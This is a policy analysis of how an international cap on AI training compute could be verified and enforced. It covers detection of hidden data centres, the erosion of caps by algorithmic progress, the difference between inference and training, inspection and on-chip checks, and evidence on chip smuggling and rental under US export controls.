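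Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The figure comes from one open-source analysis, a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, but four misses are weak evidence for a sharp limit at that size. Intelligence agencies may have better images and can combine them with other sources, so the real limit could be lower.

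Power records have a similar range. Data centres use a lot of electricity at a steady rate, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. So a steady load of 10 megawatts is a reason to visit a site, but it doesn't prove the site holds AI chips. At 0.1 megawatts, a data centre would look much like millions of American businesses.

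Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, and an owner can stay out of its records by generating power on site. Data-centre companies increasingly have commercial reasons to generate their own power, and this looks less suspicious as more of them do it.

Other methods are mostly useful for confirming a suspicion. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace. Sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but only from close by. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster.

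Concealment makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They think searching for data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but a government could probably hide clusters of 5,000 if it had the chips.

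A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters hold 100,000 chips. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, and Google has already trained Gemini models in more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government determined to break an agreement would gladly accept a 30 percent higher cost to split a training run across 20 sites. It would have to hide 20 sites instead of one, and more people would know about them, but no single site would be large enough for satellites to find reliably.

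Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. There are tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, and most contain no AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that searching is the task most likely to fail, but they still want governments to work on it.

People may be a better source than images. A secret cluster needs technicians, electricians and researchers, any of whom could report it. The draft treaty would forbid retaliation against them, offer them and their families asylum, and cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent them from reporting. But a cluster of 100 chips needs very few staff, so this method also works best for large sites.

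High demand for AI makes hiding chips expensive. At a rent of $2 an hour, 10,000 H100s earn about $175 million a year. An owner that hides them gives up most of that, because advertising to customers could expose them. To make hiding them worthwhile, a company would need to expect a large reward from a secret model that it might never be able to sell openly. Governments are therefore the main suspects, since they don't need the rent. But demand could also encourage concealment, because a strict cap would make unmonitored chips more valuable to anyone willing to break it, and smugglers would charge more for them.

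### How a fixed cap loses its grip

All these detection limits concern the size of a cluster, and the size that matters keeps falling as algorithms improve.

Suppose that a dangerous model takes a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If the requirement falls by a constant factor each year, the time until 10,000 are enough is:

years = log(100,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ log(yearly factor)

With a factor of three, that is 1 ÷ 0.477, or 2.1 years.

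| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 100,000 to 10,000 | From 100,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

The factor of three is the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. The higher factors assume faster progress, which isn't absurd, because progress compounds. If AI systems doubled the speed of algorithmic research, two years of progress would fit into one and the yearly factor would rise from three to nine. A factor of 16 requires research about two and a half times as fast as the historical rate, and a factor of 60 almost four times as fast.

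The first column shows how long the cluster takes to shrink from a size that is difficult to hide to the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. The second shows how long it takes to shrink from the same starting size until it looks like the back of a supermarket. An inspection system would have about four years between the largest and smallest of these sizes at the historical rate, and little more than one year at the fastest rate in the table.

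Better hardware further shortens the time during which satellites and power records can reveal a dangerous cluster. Scher and Thiergart report that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year, the power needed falls 4.8-fold a year, and a site that draws 100 megawatts today could provide the same capability with about 10 megawatts in a year and a half. Satellites and power records detect heat and electricity use, so they stop being effective sooner than the FLOP figures suggest.

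Regulators can respond by lowering the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that they track results on a broad set of tests and lower the cap whenever a developer reaches a known score with less compute than before. That keeps the rule up to date but makes it much harder to enforce. If efficiency triples every year, then two and a half years from now a single H100 could do what the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored can do today. Eventually the rule would have to cover ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and morally undesirable.

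A fixed cap on compute stays more useful if the aim is to stop anyone from pulling far ahead. Better algorithms help the developer with the most compute as well as everyone else, so a government might be able to tell who has the strongest models by watching only the largest clusters. This helps little if the danger comes from a particular level of capability, such as the ability to design a biological weapon, because more people reach that level each year.

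**A cap also gives companies a stronger reason to economise on compute.** Without a cap, a developer can improve its model by buying more chips or by finding a better method. If a rival finds a way to train three times as efficiently, a developer that spends $100 million on a run can match it by spending $300 million. The rival's method is therefore worth at most $200 million a run to that developer.

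Under a cap, a developer already at the limit can't improve its model by buying more compute for training. Discovering a more efficient training method would therefore be worth as much as customers will pay for a better model, which could be billions of dollars. Companies could fund the search with money they would otherwise have spent on ever larger training runs. They could hire researchers away from rivals and run thousands of small experiments below the cap. Since the cap applies to training, they could also improve answers by letting models use more compute on each question.

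How much faster algorithms would improve is uncertain. Developers can't tell whether many ideas work until they test them on a large scale, and the cap would prevent the largest tests. Falling profits could also make investors less willing to pay for research. But commercial demand would still encourage this research, because customers would keep paying for better models and more efficient algorithms would be one of the few legal ways left to build them.

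### Whether to restrict research

To close this route, Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrict research. It would cover work on better methods for training general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, improving how AI chips are made, and designing faster or more efficient chips. An international office would decide which projects governments had to monitor or ban. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal.

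Steady progress gives regulators some warning, but a sudden breakthrough might not. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of normal progress in one step. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute than any cap allows.

Enforcement looks fairly plausible at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also pay the researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

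Outside that group, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. The draft treaty's commentary acknowledges that it would be hard to detect a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers. The ban would probably stop most companies, since they need to hire, publish and sell openly. It would be least effective against a small secret group, which would also benefit most from a method that needs few chips.

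The line between general and specific research is also hard to draw. A method that lets a medical model learn from fewer scans might work on a language model too. Some AI safety research involves new training methods, so a cautious office could ban work that the treaty is meant to allow time for. In the United States, courts have never settled whether the government can declare privately created knowledge secret from the moment it exists. The government dropped the best-known case, a 1979 suit over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

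The restrictions would change which companies oppose the treaty. A training cap alone would still let chipmakers sell chips for inference, but a ban on designing better chips would leave most customers with no reason to replace the ones they own. Nvidia's current profits depend on each generation being much better than the last, so it would have far more reason to fight this treaty than one that only capped training. Scher and colleagues include the ban because more efficient chips would make secret data centres easier to hide, but they could lose the cooperation of the firms whose records they need.

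Restrictions on research matter more the longer a cap has to last. At the historical rate of progress, better algorithms would make a given amount of compute nine times as effective over two years. Regulators could allow for that by setting the initial cap about a tenth as high. Over ten years, the same rate would give a factor of 59,000, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 6 × 10^28 with today's methods. Progress may well slow before then, but no safety margin chosen in advance could cover such a range. A government could probably pause for a year or two without limiting research. A pause lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues have in mind, would require either limits on research or monitoring that keeps expanding to smaller and smaller computers.

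## Telling permitted services from prohibited training

An inspector can confirm that a data centre is switched off by reading its electricity meter. A site with 100,000 H100s draws more than 100 megawatts when running, so even a short restart would be obvious. But more than a billion people use AI services, and companies earn money from their chips only while the chips are running. If a compute limit allows those services to continue, inspectors have to find out whether a company is using its chips to serve customers or to train a prohibited model, and the two look much the same from outside the building.

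Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Much of the later work on AI starts from his proposal that operators would keep records of what their chips did and inspectors would test a sample of those records.

### How quickly a site could break the rules

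Breakout time is how long a party that breaks the rules needs to complete a prohibited training run. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in just under seven hours. An operator that stopped serving customers for that long to train a prohibited model would lose about $1.4 million in rent, at $2 an hour per chip.

Seven hours is the fastest case, and a real run would probably take longer because a job this small doesn't divide efficiently among so many chips. Even if it took three days, inspectors who came once a month would usually arrive after the model was finished. By then, as Shavit notes, someone could have copied it without leaving a trace. At such a low limit, inspections work mainly by making operators afraid of being caught. The same site would need nine and a half months to reach the highest proposed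 cap, 10^27 FLOP, which would give inspectors much more time.

### Testing the operator's records

In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip would, at random moments about ten days apart, copy the part of the model held in the chip's memory. It would also record a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that copy. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose a hash, ask for the matching transcript and rerun a short stretch of the training. If they got nearly the same result as the operator, the transcript would probably be genuine.

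The same idea works for customer services. Inspectors take a sample of past requests, run them on the model the operator says it used, and compare the answers. A model's parameters stay fixed during inference, so its fingerprint should not change between checks.

A successful rerun shows that the declared work produces the declared result, but the chips could also have done other work. Ruling that out requires measurements of the whole site.

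Reruns don't always reproduce the original result exactly, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips don't always use the same order. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think operators could remove this variation with little overhead for inference, for example by calculating with whole numbers. Training is harder to reproduce exactly. Researchers have done only limited experiments on telling genuine training records from forged ones.

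The checks take little computing power, since inspectors rerun only a sample of customers' requests. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the requests would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of answering them. Secrecy is a much bigger problem, because the inspectors' computers need real customer requests and the model itself, the developer's most valuable secret. Some AI companies let business customers choose to have no data stored. An operator could delete the records after a few days or let large customers keep their own, but it would still have to tell those customers that an inspector might test their requests.

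To protect the secrets, inspectors could do the reruns in a "trusted cluster". The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, while the operator would control everything that left the building. Inspectors could check a whole model there but take out only a pass or fail result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly describes neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues listed trusted clusters among the things that still needed to be built.

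### Measuring the whole site

To check for undeclared work, inspectors can compare the total time the chips ran with the time the declared work should have taken. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a violation to have occurred.

Chips run at very different efficiencies, which can make an honest operator look as if it is hiding work. Suppose inspectors assume that good software runs chips at 40 percent of peak speed, but an honest operator's software manages only 30 percent. If the operator used 100,000 chips, inspectors would calculate that its declared work needed only 75,000, and the other 25,000 would appear to be doing something secret. Commercial services often have this problem because customers want quick answers, and operators may run their chips less efficiently to provide them.

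The lower the cap on training compute, the more exact the accounts of chip use have to be. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours, and a site with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million in 30 days. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to explain 99 percent of the site's chip time to rule out a violation in that month. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, so ordinary variation could be as large as the remaining 1 percent. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a prohibited run would take more than nine months of the site's entire capacity, and inspectors would detect it even with fairly crude accounts.

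Power meters can also record how electricity use changes over time, though not what the chips are calculating. Training usually keeps chips busy for long periods, while customer traffic rises and falls during the day. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could rely on these patterns against a government determined to cheat, although temporary access to the operator's code would help.

Network taps reveal more by copying a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the data the declared work should have sent. The most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. Operators would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key, which could make their systems less secure.

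Precise accounting might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of new devices. One per rack would be cheaper but less exact. Few people have paid for this research. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for a leading family of designs. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, which is more than $4.1 million every five minutes.

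### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of chips (128 per group, for example), with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside.

This works because sending text to customers requires far less data than training does. Suppose a group produces 10,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, or 40 kilobytes a second. If several groups train a model with 100 billion parameters together, they must exchange an adjustment for every parameter at each step, or about 200 gigabytes. A limit of one megabyte a second leaves plenty of room for the text, but exchanging the adjustments for one training step would take more than two days. Large training runs need thousands of steps, and a thousand would take over six years.

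Each group could still train a model by itself, but much more slowly than the whole site could.

| Cap on a training run | 100,000 H100s with fast links | One group of 128 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 7.5 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 6 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 62 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 9.5 months | 620 years |

Under the lowest cap, inspectors would have more than seven months to find a violation instead of seven hours. They also wouldn't need to see the operator's code or its customers' requests. Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably impose such caps with minor changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors had physical access to check that the caps stayed in place.

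The main drawback for the operator is lost flexibility. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared resource, and under this scheme it couldn't use the same chips to serve customers during the day and do large training runs at night. Video services would need faster links than text services. Loading a new 200-gigabyte model through a link that carries one megabyte per second would take more than two days, so operators might need a supervised way to install updates.

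### Checks inside the chip

Manufacturers could build the checks into the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could record the chip's work and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a result. This would give inspectors the most complete view of what the chips did. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on data privacy.

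Existing hardware security features are probably not secure enough for agreements between rival governments. Baker and colleagues describe their record as mixed at best, partly because extra security can slow a chip or delay its release. Manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s, a fraction of the chips now in use, would cost about $120 billion.

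Experts disagree about how soon better versions could be ready. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, optimists expect large-scale production within two years at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think hardware checks between governments are impossible.

Designers could go further and make chips that block prohibited work. But whoever approved the work might then be able to shut down another country's data centres. Requiring several parties to agree before anyone blocks a chip would reduce that danger, but a cloud company would still be selling a service that outsiders could interrupt.

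### Inspectors and employees

Because the technical checks aren't ready, Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. The inspectors could count chips, examine cables and seals, and check the meters for tampering. They couldn't tell what a chip was calculating by looking at it, so they would still need the records or the limits on links. As more reliable on-chip checks became available, fewer inspections would be needed.

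Operators may worry that inspectors will steal secrets, so Shavit suggests removing the storage from sampled chips and taking the chips to a neutral site. He estimates that a worldwide system for catching training runs of about 10^25 FLOP would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching runs of 10^24 FLOP would take about ten times as many inspectors, because each run would involve a smaller share of the world's chips.

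Employees know things that instruments can't measure. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send staff to an office that inspectors control, where each person would stay for the same length of time whether or not they had anything to report. This programme could start quickly and would cost little. But a violator may rely on a small, loyal team, which could be even smaller if AI systems do more of the engineering.

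### Combining the checks

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions. Did the declared work happen? Did it follow the rules? Did the known data centres do anything else? Are there any hidden data centres? Inspectors need good answers to all four, since a violator will look for the weakest one.

The paper describes six layers of checks that could each answer all four questions:

- security features inside the chips
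- network taps
- power meters and other sensors, combined with reruns
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with employees
- national intelligence agencies

The layers mostly fail for different reasons, so a flaw in the chips won't necessarily affect the interviews. Employees may also reveal attempts to interfere with the technical checks. In mid-2025, though, only the three layers that rely on people and intelligence agencies were close to usable. The paper also focuses on activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, so the draft treaty's limit is below the scale these methods are meant to cover.

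More layers can also mean more false alarms. Suppose a site runs 100,000 jobs a day and a test wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. Inspectors would have to make about 1,000 inquiries every day. If one job broke the rules and the test had a 90 percent chance of catching it, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

A second, independent test with the same error rates could reduce the number of inquiries or catch more violations, but not both. If inspectors investigate only the jobs that both tests flag, they get about 10 false alarms a day, but their chance of catching the violation falls to 81 percent. If they investigate every job that either test flags, the chance rises to 99 percent, but there are almost twice as many false alarms as with one test.

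Random sampling needs far fewer inquiries. A prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP uses as much chip time as the whole site provides in seven hours. If inspectors pick eight chip-hours at random each day and ask the operator to prove what each chip was doing, they have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one from the run. The chance is similar whether the run takes seven hours or a month. If 1 percent of these checks wrongly flag permitted work, inspectors would get a false alarm about once every 12 days.

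The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a false record, which researchers haven't yet shown. Even if they can, they might find the violation too late to stop it. Testing every job makes sense mainly if inspectors need to stop a run before it finishes.

When a result is unclear, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors first ask for an explanation. Inspectors could then investigate further, demand more intrusive checks or, as one of the last steps, order a temporary pause. At $2 an hour per chip, a day's pause would cost a site of 100,000 chips $4.8 million, so an honest company would want inspectors to have strong evidence before ordering one.

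### Where training begins

Even perfect records wouldn't settle every case. Training changes a model's parameters and inference doesn't, but some common ways of using AI involve both.

**Reinforcement learning** consists largely of running the model. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. By a common approximation, producing a token takes two FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes six. But chips usually run much less efficiently when producing tokens than when learning from them. If they run at 5 percent of peak speed during the attempts and at 40 percent during the adjustments, the attempts account for a quarter of the FLOP and almost three-quarters of the chip time.

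Regulators setting a training cap therefore have to decide whether the attempts count. If the attempts don't count, a developer can use as much computing power as it likes on practice, but counting them requires inspectors to distinguish practice from paid work, and a coding assistant may do exactly the same thing in both. The developer might also save a customer's session and train on it a month later. Reinforcement learning is also harder to verify. One way to detect forged training records is to require a random order for the training data, but in reinforcement learning the data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

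**Fine-tuning for a client** is training, usually on a very small scale. If a bank pays to adapt a model with 100 billion parameters to 100 million tokens of its documents, the work takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 25 minutes on 100 H100s. That is far below the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. Ten thousand clients could each order such a version, and none of the versions would be much more capable than the original model. But if a developer applied thousands of rounds to the same model, the total training could become significant. Inspectors would need a record of which model each version came from and how much training it had received. Many clients would consider even that information confidential.

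**Training one model on another's outputs** can put most of the computation outside the new model's training run. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of text, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP of inference. A developer then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on that text, which takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The training run is well under the limit, but the two steps together exceed it, even without counting the computation used to develop the larger model.

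If regulators count all the computing behind a model, including what was used to produce its training data, ordinary developers who use AI-written data could break the cap, but if they count only the final training run, small models can inherit abilities from much larger ones. One company may also generate the data and another train on it, and the seller might know only that a customer placed a very large order. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could show where a sample of their data came from and hand over the program that generated any artificial data. That would help inspectors find the larger model, but they would still need a rule for how much of its computing to count.

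**Long reasoning at the time of use** is easy to classify as a service rather than training because the parameters don't change. With a 100-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, while a million tokens of reasoning takes a thousand times as much. However, Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on training compute can miss abilities that come from reasoning. He thinks the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would cover these abilities only if regulators greatly stretched its definition of training.

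Caputo was writing when reports suggested that larger pre-training runs were producing disappointing models, but his argument doesn't depend on those reports. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of inference a day without breaking a training cap. Regulators could limit inference too, but that would directly affect the customers whom a training cap is supposed to spare.

### Inspect the chips or switch them off

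Scher and colleagues would let current services continue under inspection, although they admit that this would impose costs on the industry and could expose sensitive information. The strongest reason to switch the chips off instead is that most of the technical checks don't exist yet, and a large site could finish a prohibited training run within a day. Guards and a power meter could verify a shutdown now. But a shutdown would be the most expensive kind of restriction, because it would take away services that people already use.

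The choice depends partly on how much harm a single missed run could do. If one model could cause an irreversible disaster, a 90 percent chance of discovering the run afterwards isn't good enough. If the danger would build up over several generations of models, the same chance of being caught might deter most companies. Under a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would also have weeks or months to act, and the case for a general shutdown is much weaker.

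Under a low cap, the most promising compromise is to keep serving customers from small groups of chips with slow outside links. Governments could switch off the large training clusters until better checks were available, or allow a few to operate under much closer inspection. Most users would keep their services, and inspectors wouldn't have to read users' requests.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken this arrangement too. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then in two years a group of 128 H100s could train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today in about 25 days, instead of seven and a half months. Regulators could make the groups smaller, but the groups would still have to be large enough to run the models that customers wanted.

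## What export controls show about demand and evasion

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, where many companies want and can afford them. No government has yet tried to enforce a cap on training runs, so these controls are the best available evidence of how well a compute restriction works when demand is strong.

Export controls are probably easier to evade than a well-run global cap on computing power would be. Someone who smuggles chips to China can start with chips that a buyer in another country obtained legally. If governments tracked every chip from the factory, far fewer would be available to divert. The controls also lack China's support. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Singapore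 prosecutes fraud but doesn't enforce unilateral US export controls. A treaty would at least commit its members to act against sellers on their own territory.

In other respects a global cap would be harder to enforce. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell American companies the chips it can't sell to Chinese ones, so the controls cost it fairly little. A global cap would bind the richest companies in the world, and some of them might look for ways around it. Enforcement might also have to be much stricter, because a few thousand chips are enough to break a low cap on training runs, whereas China can acquire thousands of restricted chips and remain far behind the United States.

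The test is also messy because the rules keep changing. As of September 2026, the US government still barred sales of the A100, the H100 and the Blackwell chips but would consider sales of the H20 and the faster H200 case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. China discourages purchases of American chips because it wants its companies to use Huawei's, although it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. So the amount of smuggling doesn't depend only on American enforcement.

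### When smuggling pays

A smuggler weighs the profit from a delivery against the loss if the authorities catch it. Suppose the goods are worth V, buyers pay a premium m on top of that, and p is the chance that the authorities catch the shipment. In that case the smuggler loses the goods and pays a penalty F. The expected profit is

(1 − p) × mV − p × (V + F)

which is positive as long as

p < mV ÷ (mV + V + F)

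A smuggler who sells $10 million worth of servers at a 50 percent premium earns $5 million if the delivery succeeds. If it fails, the smuggler loses the servers and pays a penalty of twice their value, a total loss of $30 million. Smuggling is therefore profitable on average while the chance of capture is below 5 ÷ 35, or about 14 percent. With a premium of 100 percent, the break-even chance rises to 25 percent. The table gives the break-even chance for other combinations. All the penalties are illustrative.

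| Premium | Smuggler only loses the goods | Penalty of twice their value | Penalty of ten times their value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 22% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% | 4% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| 300% | 75% | 50% | 21% |

Reported premiums fall mostly in the middle of this range. Epoch AI thinks resale prices in China could be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. In one case, hardware that cost about $50 million reportedly sold for $103 million, a premium of just over 100 percent. In another, $180 million of hardware sold for $230 million, a premium of 28 percent. Brokers take a share of these sums, so smugglers' margins are smaller and a lower chance of being caught would be enough to deter them.

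The authorities appear to intercept very little. Malaysian customs has linked one network to more than $25 million of seizures in at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. In a separate investigation, the US government seized over $50 million in hardware and cash, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. These seizures total about 3 percent of the $2.5 billion of chips in the largest smuggling indictment so far, which accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro. The 3 percent isn't a capture rate, because the figures come from different cases and periods. But intercepting 14 percent of that one alleged scheme would have meant seizing $350 million.

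More often, investigators uncover a scheme after the chips have arrived. The smuggler then makes the sale but still faces the penalty, so smuggling is profitable if the chance of punishment is below the premium times the goods' value, divided by the penalty (mV ÷ F). With a penalty of twice the goods' value, that threshold is 25 percent at a 50 percent premium and 50 percent at a 100 percent premium. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of all smuggling is discovered. If every discovery led to the full penalty, smugglers would just break even at the lower premium. Some discoveries lead only to a news story, so the deterrent is weaker than that.

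The formula leaves out prison, which may frighten people more than a fine. It also treats each delivery separately, although catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deliveries. If each delivery has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, someone who makes ten has a 65 percent chance of being caught at least once, and prosecutors may then charge all ten. In October 2025 a Houston businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of chips over about seven months.

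Strong demand makes deterrence harder by raising the premium on smuggled chips. Successful enforcement can raise it too, because buyers bid more for the scarcer chips that get through. At a premium of 300 percent, smuggling would stay profitable until the authorities caught half of all deliveries. But buyers would then be paying four times the normal price, and most would have to buy fewer chips.

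### How many chips got through

In the best-known early estimate, published in 2025, Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China during 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI built on their work in April 2026 and estimated with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3 percent of the world's.

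Epoch AI used evidence from both ends of the trade to estimate how much computing power had been smuggled into China. Outside China, it collected cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or been diverted. These added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered the total to account for false claims and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave an estimate of about 530,000.

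Reporters had counted sellers inside China and asked how much they sold. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the likely annual sales of each (204 to 12,000 chips), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer, which gave about 700,000. It ran both calculations repeatedly with random values from the plausible ranges and averaged the results, giving more weight to the estimate based on missing chips. The combined median is still close to the higher figure because both sets of results include some very large totals, which pull the average up.

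Most of the uncertainty about the total comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI thinks the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The true total would be ten times the known cases at 10 percent and 1.25 times at 80 percent. The central estimate of 25 percent is partly based on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

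Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the known diverted computing power. The Supermicro indictment covers about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, accounts for about 111,000. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the $2.5 billion of hardware to China, although it alleges that most of the rest went there too. Epoch AI allows that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have reached China. If both cases turned out to be much smaller than alleged, the estimate would fall substantially.

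The similarity between Epoch AI's and CNAS's numbers is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because Epoch AI took some of its figures for sellers from CNAS. Customs statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries often record the same trade differently, and the totals don't show which servers held restricted chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the median estimate for the same two years.

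C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only the chips it could document and found far less. Its records cover $1.7 million of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, and $13.4 million of shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It says these figures almost certainly understate the trade. Prosecutors, who can demand a company's records, have described a single scheme more than 150 times as large.

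Smuggling has grown, mainly because smugglers switched to better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their computing power tripled. Changes in the law probably contributed. Smugglers reportedly brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China during the three months of 2025 when the United States blocked the H20. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the block ended, at least at first, apparently because buyers preferred legal chips when they could get them.

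### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also legally rent chips located in other countries. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the ban didn't expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that cloud computing fell outside its rules because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer.

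Demand moved to Southeast Asia, where Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips and developers built data centres to serve Chinese customers. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what China could use to train the most advanced models. Their share is higher for training because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

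These numbers are rough. In April the newsletter put the rented share at more than a third of all Chinese computing power, then lowered the figure after building a new model. But the amount of rented computing power was clearly large and growing quickly. Sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled in the previous two years.

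A company that rents openly doesn't have to pay a smuggler's premium or worry about customs. The smugglers' remaining customers presumably include organisations that want the chips in China, for example to protect sensitive data. The rental market probably also keeps the premium down, since buyers can rent if smuggled chips are too expensive. Closing that market could therefore make smuggling more profitable. If the premium rose from 50 to 100 percent, the break-even chance of capture in the example would rise from 14 to 25 percent.

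Chinese companies also wanted to own chips abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for permission to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have added roughly as much computing power as the whole rented pool. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, is under investigation for smuggling. Founded in 2023, it became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. By late 2025 it had bought $4.6 billion of that hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for.

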